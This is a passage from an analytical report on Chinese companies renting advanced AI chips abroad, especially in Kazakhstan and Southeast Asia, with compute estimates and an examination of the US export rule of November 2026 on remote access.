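Access to the chips depends on US export licenses. Firebird opened a large data center in Armenia in August 2026, and *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the license matters more than the number of chips. Kazakhstan seems to be following the same model. At the Armenian opening, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named both countries as part of an effort to expand AI computing capacity internationally, according to DKNews.kz's *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure*. AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that Firebird has obtained an export license for 45,000 Nvidia chips for its Kazakh data center. AiSeek publishes machine-written summaries, so both the license and the number need better confirmation. The number is plausible,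 because at the chips per megawatt in Humain's latest plan in Saudi Arabia, Firebird's 164 megawatts could power about 52,000.

If AiSeek is right, the license covers more chips than G42 or Humain got in November 2025. Washington would also have the same leverage over Firebird as it has over those companies, because Firebird would need further approvals for its planned expansion to 100,000 chips.

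Kazakhstan has joined rival American and Chinese initiatives. In June 2026 it entered Pax Silica, a US-backed arrangement on chips, minerals and supply chains. In July it became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. AiSeek reports on a draft State Department warning that members of the Chinese-led body might be excluded from Pax Silica. It also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Central Asian countries could work with anyone on AI infrastructure. Kazakhstan has long tried to stay on good terms with both powers, which makes it attractive to Chinese customers but could make American officials more careful about the next license.

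### Are Chinese or Russian companies using it?

No Chinese or Russian company has been documented renting advanced AI chips in Central Asia. Tokayev said in October that domestic companies and researchers use the two supercomputers. The operators mention start-ups, universities and public services in their descriptions, but no customer from China or Russia.

A foreign company might be able to rent chips through Alem.Cloud. NITEC says Alem.Cloud's resources will be accessible to everyone. According to Astana Hub, the state technology park, an applicant chooses the number of chips and the rental period on a website, describes the project and signs with the organization's electronic signature. A Kazakh subsidiary of a Chinese company might be able to do this, much as the developer in Malaysia rented through a local company. But this is a guess about what the form allows, not evidence of who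 has used the service.

Central Asia also has very few chips to rent. Even if NITEC gave a Chinese developer all of Alem.Cloud, the developer would have 496 H200s, fewer than the Blackwell chips in seven of INF's 32 racks. A Russian company might gain even less. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, has its own supercomputer, Chervonenkis, which ranks three places above Alem.Cloud despite using Nvidia's older A100 chips.

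Data Center Valley could change this, because the government wants to sell the project's computing power abroad and expects about $3 billion a year in export revenue. Mussin said Firebird already had service agreements with major global companies but did not name them. Chinese investors may take part, but that would not show who rents the chips. Gaw Capital, for example, could own a building in Ekibastuz and lease it to an American company. If Gaw Capital wanted to fill the building with its own B200s, the headquarters test would apply because it is a Hong Kong company.

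### The bitcoin miners of 2021

Kazakhstan has taken in computing from China once before. Bitcoin miners run machines that repeat one simple calculation, competing to add the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public record and collect a reward. China dominated the business until spring 2021, when the authorities began shutting mines down. Many owners trucked their machines across the border to Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheap.

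The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used the IP addresses of miners in several large mining pools to estimate where the world's cryptocurrency mining took place.

| Share of world bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
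| Russia | 5.9% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

Kazakhstan's share more than doubled in four months, but most of that increase would have happened even if no machine had moved. If China's 46% had been switched off and everyone else had carried on as before, Kazakhstan's 8.2% would have become 8.2 out of the remaining 54, or about 15% of the new total. Only the last three points of the increase need another explanation, such as machines arriving from China.

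However, the Financial Times collected figures from ten mining companies in 2021 and counted almost 88,000 machines brought in from China. That many machines would draw roughly 120 to 290 megawatts, depending on the model. The upper figure is close to the planned capacity of Data Center Valley's first phase.

The Chinese figures are even less reliable than they look. China's recorded share of world mining rose from zero in August to a fifth by January. The Cambridge researchers concluded that some miners had probably kept working in secret, hiding their location behind foreign internet addresses, so part of the apparent move out of China probably did not happen.

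The new load strained Kazakhstan's grid. Electricity consumption rose by about 8% in 2021, several times the usual rate, and officials blamed cryptocurrency miners, many of them unregistered. The grid operator began rationing power to mines that autumn. In early January 2022 the government shut down the internet during mass protests, disconnecting the mines. Later that month the grid operator cut off power to the registered miners. On January 25 a grid failure blacked out much of southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, whose power systems are connected. The miners had added to the strain on an aging system, but they did not necessarily cause that failure.

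Some owners then sent their machines on to the United States or Russia, and others left them idle. The Cambridge figures can't show how many machines went to each country or sat unused. Between August and January, Kazakhstan's share fell by about five percentage points, the United States' share rose by about two, and Russia's fell by more than half. The largest gain was in China, where much of the mining had probably been hidden.

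### Why AI training is harder to move

A cryptocurrency-mining machine can work almost anywhere with electricity and a basic internet connection. It transfers very little data and doesn't need to communicate with neighboring machines. If the power fails for an hour, the owner loses an hour's income. Miners could put their machines in old warehouses and shipping containers, cool them with fans and start earning within days. They also owned the machines and needed no American license to take them to Kazakhstan.

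An AI cluster needs a specialized building, a fast network between its chips and a steady power supply, because a power cut stops the whole job. Racks like INF's also need liquid cooling. Moving the hardware from Malaysia to Kazakhstan would require a US license, and a customer that only rents has no hardware to move. It can move its data and sign a new contract, which may be quicker than trucking machines across a border, but only if another operator already has suitable chips to rent. Kazakhstan could accept miners within months because they brought their own machines, while a Chinese AI developer would have to wait for Firebird's machines.

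The miners' experience is a better guide to the power supply, because data centers would put a similar load on the grid. Data Center Valley does have the advantage of being planned, registered and close to the power stations.

### Sanctioned goods on the way to Russia

American officials have another reason to be careful about Kazakhstan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries banned exports of many goods to Russia, and trade with Russia's neighbors suddenly grew. *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a 2023 paper by Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, examines this growth.

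They used detailed export statistics to compare Western sales to Russia with sales to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan before and after the invasion. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods that enter one can continue to Russia with few checks. Growth in trade alone would be weak evidence of rerouting, because the three economies were also receiving Russian migrants and money. The economists therefore compared sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones. If local demand explained the growth, there was no obvious reason for sales of sanctioned products to grow faster.

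Exports to Russia fell sharply while exports to the three neighbors rose, especially exports of sanctioned products, which strongly suggests that some of the goods were going on to Russia. The extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports, so it replaced only part of what Russia had lost. The method cannot trace individual shipments or distinguish goods that reached Kazakhstan from goods that exporters declared for Kazakhstan but that never arrived.

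The study is relevant to the diversion of AI chips. A server that enters Kazakhstan legally could go on to Russia by the same roads as other sanctioned goods, though a few racks missing from a licensed data center would be easier to notice than a truckload of washing machines. The study can't show whether anyone in Russia rents computing power in Kazakhstan, because customs statistics don't record rentals.

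## What can be done with computing power rented abroad?

INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days of training. That is close to public estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent arranged to rent in Japan could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the same time. American developers have since used several times as much computing power on a single model, but either cluster could train a capable model from scratch.

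### From chips to operations

The amount of training a cluster can do is a simple product:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share in use × seconds

The third term is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A well-run cluster gets roughly 40% of its advertised speed.

The advertised speed depends on the length of the numbers. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026), an entry in a research group's database of large data centers, equates 84,000 H100s with 1.67 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by Aqib Zakaria for a newsletter on Chinese technology. That gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Ninety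 days are about 7.8 million seconds, so for INF's chips:

2,304 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵

If the share of computing power in use were 30%, the result would be 1.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 2.2 × 10²⁵. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek has done, could nearly double the result. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of about two.

The table applies the same arithmetic to three clusters and compares them with the computing used to train two models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to public estimates.

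| Cluster | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3 | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 20 days | 7 years |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 13 months |
| ByteDance's project in Johor, if full | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 to 2 days | 5 months |

### Was INF's cluster too small?

Tan judges that INF had enough chips to fine-tune, or adapt, an existing frontier model, but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train a new one. That phrase implies a factor of at least 100, but to match Grok 4 in 90 days, INF would have needed about 64,000 chips, 28 times as many as it had. The gap to the best American models of late 2026 is probably wider, but their developers don't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

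The remark looks too strong when judged against Chinese models. INF's cluster could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run in three weeks. Nick Corvino, who wrote ChinaTalk's companion estimate, suspects that Chinese developers understate how much computing power they use, so he multiplies DeepSeek's figure by 1.5. With that adjustment, the run would still take only a month.

V3 is an old model by now, and a better comparison would be Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but models of this kind use only a small part of them at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter in use, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Suppose K3 uses the same fraction of its parameters as its predecessor Kimi K2, which used 32 billion out of a trillion. That makes about 90 billion.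 On 30 trillion tokens, the training run would take:

6 × (90 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵

INF's cluster could do that in under three months, but both inputs to this estimate are guesses, and later stages of training would add to the total. Developing a new model also takes more computing than the final run alone, because a developer first uses a great deal of it on experiments and failed attempts.

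Tan is roughly right about a company that wants to match OpenAI. A company that only wants to match good Chinese models could do a lot with 2,304 Blackwell GPUs if it had the engineers and data, but INF has shown no sign of trying to match them.

### Which models did Chinese companies train abroad?

Reporters have named the companies that train abroad more often than the models they train there. In November 2025, Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* listed Alibaba and ByteDance among the firms training in Southeast Asia. Tan writes that the two "seem to have primarily relied" on rented Nvidia chips there for their most advanced models. Neither account links a particular version of Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao to a particular data center.

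Semafor reports that the companies used Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. The H20 is good at running finished models but poor at training new ones. A company that could rent H100s or Blackwells in Malaysia would have little reason to train on H20s, so either this detail is wrong or much of the work was something other than training large models.

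The most specific allegation came on July 22, 2026, days after Moonshot released K3, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of getting restricted chips abroad. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". His wording is more cautious than the many headlines reporting that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, and it names no data center.

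The two parts of the charge also differ legally, because under the headquarters test Moonshot would have needed a license to acquire the servers but not to rent them.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's outputs, and that researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation.

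Chinese companies' statements about their own business may be better evidence. Faisal reports that in November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new US rule would limit the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. A company that trained all its models in China would have no obvious reason to tell its shareholders this. Alibaba warned more vaguely that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers around the world, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

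People in the data-center business told the Chinese magazine Caijing in August 2026 that many Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise known as 外训内推, or "train abroad, run at home". This fits the technical evidence, but the claim comes from people who sell the service.

### How much of China's computing power is abroad?

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Zakaria used this measure in spring 2026 to count China's supply from each source.

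| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On the central estimates, 36% of the total is rented. If the rented amount varied across its range and the rest stayed at its central estimate, the rented share would be between a quarter and a half.

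Zakaria calls the estimate of rented computing power "the mother of all uncertainties". It comes from a simulation that draws thousands of times from a plausible range for each known cluster, then adds an allowance for clusters nobody has found. The largest single unknown is a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Zakaria also asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their computing serves companies based in China, and none would say. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and cooling equipment that Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam holds the equivalent of 84,000 H100s, but this evidence doesn't show who rents the chips.

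Corvino estimated the total from how much computing China's AI services and training runs need, and also got 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on an assumption that 20% of all the chips China has are working at any moment. The workloads required only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which Corvino divided by that 20%. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million.

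The training part of that estimate looks low. Corvino puts all of China's training and related research at about 298 million H100-hours a year. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan, running continuously, would supply about 328 million. This one rental would then more than cover China's training and related research, which is hard to believe unless Tencent uses most of those chips for something else.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range for rentals, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the total available to rent worldwide. King calculated it by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the computing power that American AI developers had reserved. China could not have rented all of this, because other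 customers were renting too. The lower figure is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

A separate estimate of smuggling helps turn these numbers into a share of the computing power China uses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled computing reached 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), with the central figure making up roughly a third of China's total. That total appears to include legal purchases, domestic chips and smuggled chips, but not rentals, so China would own about 2 million. Adding King's 670,000 makes the rented share 25%, and adding Zakaria's million makes it 34%. The Institute for Progress figure that Garcia Herrero cites is slightly lower, at 23%. A quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate, but the true share could be well outside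 that range.

Zakaria doubts that China can use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency (network delay). This is mostly wrong, as one reader pointed out under the article, because the heavy data traffic in a training run stays inside one building. Latency would matter if somebody tried to join clusters in several countries into one machine, so China cannot easily train a single model on a million rented H100-equivalents spread across those clusters, though it can train many models on them at once.

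Even with the rentals, China has far less computing power than the United States. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much as the entire Chinese AI industry. For a Chinese developer short of good chips, a large training run this year can therefore depend on renting a cluster of Blackwells.

### Have military users rented chips abroad?

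In August 2024 Reuters reported that state-linked Chinese bodies were trying to get American technology through cloud services. Tan puts the number of such bodies at eleven or more. The report is evidence of demand, but it does not establish that they used the technology, and "state-linked" is a broad term in a country where the state runs most universities. The report also predates the large Blackwell clusters in Southeast Asia.

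The most serious newer reporting is about Alibaba, the main customer and backer of Megaspeed in Singapore. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation from November 2026, which found that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba and that Alibaba had helped found Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with ties to China's military. According to Faisal, researchers at the lab have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. Alibaba called the allegations "groundless".

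These facts would amount to military use of rented chips only if the lab's researchers ran their projects on Megaspeed's machines or on other foreign machines that Alibaba rented. Neither summary of the investigation reports that they did. Alibaba has its own data centers in China and could support a laboratory in Hangzhou without sending any of the work to Southeast Asia.

The US Defense Department made a broader accusation on June 8, 2026, when it added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. The list, which Congress ordered in 2021, grew from about 130 names to 188. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (Tang, 2026) explains that it covers companies that contribute to China's defense industry as well as those the armed forces control. Baidu called its inclusion "entirely baseless".

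The stated grounds for listing Alibaba have little to do with computing. According to ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), the Pentagon asserts that Alibaba is affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies and contributes to the defense industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba, which sued in June, says it has an independent board, no military license and no relationship with the commission. It also says that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules, and argues in its petition that being regulated by the ministry does not make it an affiliate.

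The case was still open in late October, when a judge gave Alibaba a partial victory. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that the order protects Pentagon contractors that share lobbyists with Alibaba but leaves the company on the list. Other companies have done better. In August an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record didn't support its listing, and told a lower court to reconsider the case. The biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won an injunction that blocked its own listing. The Pentagon may hold classified evidence, but judging by the public record, its list doesn't reliably show whether a company does military work.

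INF's racks also have a military connection through the supply chain. PC Gamer notes that the US blacklisted Inspur, which owns part of Aivres, over claims that it had worked on Chinese military supercomputers. This is a reason to ask who profits from the sale, but it isn't evidence of what INF runs on the machines.

The lack of a documented military tenant is only weak reassurance, because Corvino found that military computing leaves "essentially no public trace". Corvino estimated 45,000 H100-equivalents for surveillance, military-related and industrial uses together, but had less confidence in that number than in any other.

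### What an army would want to rent

Rented chips suit military work that is not urgent. An analyst could train a model to find aircraft in satellite photographs, search years of intercepted messages for a name, or run a simulated battle a million times with small changes. Tan notes that the American military uses the same kinds of chips for its automated targeting projects.

Developers could train a weapon's AI model anywhere, including on servers rented abroad, but the weapon can't depend on those servers in the field. A drone may have a fraction of a second to tell a truck from a tank while the enemy jams its radio link, so it needs a small chip on board to run the model.

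An army would still have good reasons to avoid foreign data centers. The operator, its government or American intelligence might be able to see what the customer is doing, and the training data alone could reveal which targets interest the army. The army could also lose access when it most needed it. In a war over Taiwan, for example, Washington would surely press every operator in the region to cut off Chinese customers, and the drone strikes in the Gulf showed that data centers can become targets. A customer doing military intelligence work would also lose the legal cover that made these rentals safe for operators.

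China's armed forces may not need the extra capacity either. Many image-recognition models take less than a thousandth of the computing used in INF's 90-day run. A single server with eight B200s could do a thousandth of that run in about 26 days, and China has the equivalent of well over a million H100s at home. Foreign clusters are most useful to developers of very large general models, and in China those developers are mostly civilian companies.

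### The civilian route

China's armed forces can benefit from a model trained abroad without renting computing power themselves. Suppose a private company trains a large language model in Malaysia on public text, brings it back to China and releases it. A military institute downloads the model and fine-tunes it on secret documents, using its own machines. The operator in Malaysia has served an ordinary commercial customer, and no military data have left China.

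Military researchers have already put a foreign model to their own use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. Meta never intended the model for them.

Kimi K3 would be at least as easy to get, because it is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits in the memory of three servers with eight H200 chips each. An institute could therefore run K3 on 24 chips, although training it took far more.

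The contribution of the foreign chips is harder to estimate. If Moonshot or Alibaba had been unable to rent abroad, each would still have trained a model at home, later or on a smaller scale, and the army could have used that instead. The military value of offshore training is therefore the difference between the model trained abroad and the one that would have been trained at home. That difference might be slight for summarizing documents, but it could be large for finding flaws in an enemy's software, where the best models are far ahead of those a year older.

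## What does the US rule of November 2026 forbid, and what are the arguments over it?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to provide advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if they know it will rent a Chinese company the computing power of more than about 757 H100s or 333 B200s. The rule also requires a license for most shipments of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them there.

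BIS justifies the rule by saying that this much computing power can train and run general AI models with military uses, such as helping with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule therefore covers civilian developers, whose models an army could later adapt. The rule's text uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, which the Trump administration adopted by executive order.

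### Controlling a rental through the chip

The license is still for moving the chips, and BIS did not redefine remote access as an export. A company needs a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will directly or indirectly serve restricted users above the threshold. The rule applies the headquarters test to these users and covers companies from Macau and the D:5 countries. Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its 2009 position on cloud computing. A Malaysian operator still needs no US license to rent 50 of its existing chips to a start-up in Shanghai.

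The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. Under US export law, a change in how somebody uses an item can count as a transfer within a country, even if the item doesn't move. If an operator in Tokyo buys 5,000 B200s for Japanese customers and a year later rents half of them to a developer in Shenzhen, the operator then needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export, so buying servers secondhand does not avoid the rule. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid it either. US export rules often exempt foreign goods with a small share of American content, but not when the seller knows of a use that this rule prohibits.

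BIS says it will review license applications case by case. A Chinese company's subsidiary that tried to buy chips abroad faced a stricter standard, a presumption of denial, so renting may still be easier than buying. It is too early to tell how many licenses BIS will grant.

Chinese developers can still take finished models back to China. In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the export classification that the rule had created for model weights.

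The rule also covers companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country subject to the license requirement. Without this provision, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might order its own from a factory in a third country.

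### How many chips is too many?

The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,840:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to restricted users. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips. INF Tech's GB200s in Jakarta are slightly faster, with a TPP of about 40,000 each. Four of its 32 racks would stay under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it.

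| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud, Kazakhstan, if one Chinese tenant took all of it | 496 H200s | 8 | 0.7 |
| The former bitcoin miner's servers in Brisbane | About 2,400 H100s | 38 | 3 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 GB200s | 92 | 8 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 | 45 |
| ByteDance's project in Johor, if full | 36,000 B200s | 1,296 | 108 |

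The rule makes it hard to train the largest models on rented chips but leaves room for useful smaller projects. A developer that stays below the threshold, with 757 H100s, could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about five months, though repeating Grok 4's would take around 50 years. Fine-tuning an existing model needs much less computing power than either.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, but could not easily combine them for a single training run.

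It is less clear how the limit applies to several customers in one data center. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in a restricted country, which suggests a separate limit for each customer. The law firm Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve restricted users from the rest, which suggests a combined limit. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s in the same data center, the operator would need a license under a combined limit but not under separate ones. The firm names the threshold and how computing power is counted toward it as key issues for companies to raise in public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

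### TikTok's exemption

The license requirement for serving Chinese tenants does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which select the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. BIS says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, because recommending videos is the core of TikTok. Thailand approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. If most of the project's servers are for recommendations, the operator may not need a license to let ByteDance use them.

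But ByteDance also develops Doubao, a family of general AI models, and the chips that run video recommendations in the evening can train a language model overnight. An operator that does not monitor its tenants' work would have to take ByteDance's word for how it uses the chips. Separately, the exemption does not remove the license requirement for shipping new chips to Thailand.

### Ninety days for existing tenants

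Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to restricted users before the rule came out may apply for a license to continue. They must receive it within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027. Applying by then isn't enough, so operators also depend on how quickly BIS processes applications.

An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because export law normally punishes an unlicensed transfer with fines or prosecution. BIS may have chosen it because an operator that continues an old rental has not moved a chip or changed how it is used, so it is hard to say what the operator has transferred. The threat is serious for a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business, but less so for one that plans to run its present machines until they wear out.

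### Five countries that now need licenses

Under the second part of the rule, BIS now requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The older requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the Gulf states and Kazakhstan, are also back in force.

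Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license for the five countries. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its data centers in Johor without one, while Malaysia's YTL has to apply. In return, suppliers have to report the exempt shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says they must do so monthly.

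The two parts of the rule work independently, as these examples show.

| Who installs new chips, and for whom | License for the destination? | License because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor, 2,000 B200s for a Shanghai developer | Yes | Yes |
| American cloud company in Johor, for the same developer | No, but reports | Yes |
| Japanese operator in Japan, for the same developer | No | Yes |
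| Malaysian operator in Johor, 2,000 B200s for an Australian bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator in Johor, for a Chinese shopping site's recommendations | Yes | No |
| Kazakh operator, 400 H200s for a Shanghai developer | Yes | No |

The second row applies to Oracle, which runs a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor. As an American company, Oracle can bring in chips without a destination license, but it needs a license to serve ByteDance above the threshold unless the work falls under the exemption for recommender systems.

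Both parts still appear not to cover data centers inside the United States. If so, a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia that it may not rent in Johor, which would be odd.

### Nvidia stops shipping

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Partners such as Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt would continue once the companies had worked out how to comply. An industry insider told Yicai Global two days later that it was temporary.

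The halt, as reported, goes further than the rule, which lets American companies in those countries keep receiving chips and gives some shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period. Suppliers have good reason to be cautious in the first weeks, because a delivery that breaks the rule could bring a penalty, which is worse than annoying a customer with a delay. But even a short halt matters because the region is building so many data centers.

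Lenders have become nervous too. Yicai Global reports that when a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients tried to extend its loans, the lenders delayed the process, citing due diligence. This is a single case from an unnamed company, but it is what one would expect where landlords borrow against leases with large tenants.

Tencent and Alibaba have both warned of effects on their business, but the damage depends largely on which licenses BIS grants before February 17.

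Host governments have to decide how much to help enforce the rule. Wen (2026) writes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that part of the region's appeal was its professed neutrality, or eagerness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. Under the rule, that neutrality could bring penalties, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Malaysia's 2025 permit rule would not meet this concern by itself, because it covers chips that leave the country, while the new US rule covers tenants who log in.

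Beijing objected at once, and on November 17 foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). The commerce ministry said the same day that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*), but it did not say what they would be.

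### Were the old rentals legal?

The rule also contains contestable claims about whether past rentals were legal. As with INF's racks, the answer depends largely on whether the chips were "for" the Chinese tenant under the headquarters test.

Operators can cite in their favor BIS's letters of 2009 and 2014 and the new rule itself. BIS says in the rule that it is "establishing new restrictions", which would be odd if the old ones already covered these rentals. The operators' argument is strong when they bought chips before finding customers, but weaker for deals like INF's, where the tenant came first.

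The 90-day deadline makes this question urgent. To get a license, an operator will presumably have to tell BIS which Chinese companies it serves, how many chips they use and when the service began. If BIS believes the original purchase was illegal, the application could become evidence against the applicant. But an operator that does not apply risks losing its supply of chips. BIS could ease the problem by promising not to use the applications to punish past rentals, but it would then be giving up its claim to have had authority over them.

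### What Congress could add

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer basis for controlling rentals. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, and it would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to any item under its jurisdiction. The Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026). There was no sign by early December that the Senate had passed it.

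BIS imposed its new control without the Act by attaching it to the chips. That works well for a shipment that has not yet left the factory. It works less well for a cluster that has been running in Johor since 2024, because the operator could argue in court that it has not exported, reexported or transferred anything. Under the Act, BIS could regulate the access itself without having to identify a transfer.

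The Act could also cover data centers in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the Act's aim as clarifying that some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States falls under export-control law. That would close the route through Virginia. But the Act would only give BIS the power to write such a rule, and BIS would still have to decide which customers and how many chips to cover.

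Lawmakers may be able to pass it as part of the annual defense bill. Wen reports that they were trying to add several export-control measures to that bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and often uses to enact legislation that has stalled on its own. The administration would find such measures harder to withdraw than a BIS rule.

### Is the policy consistent?

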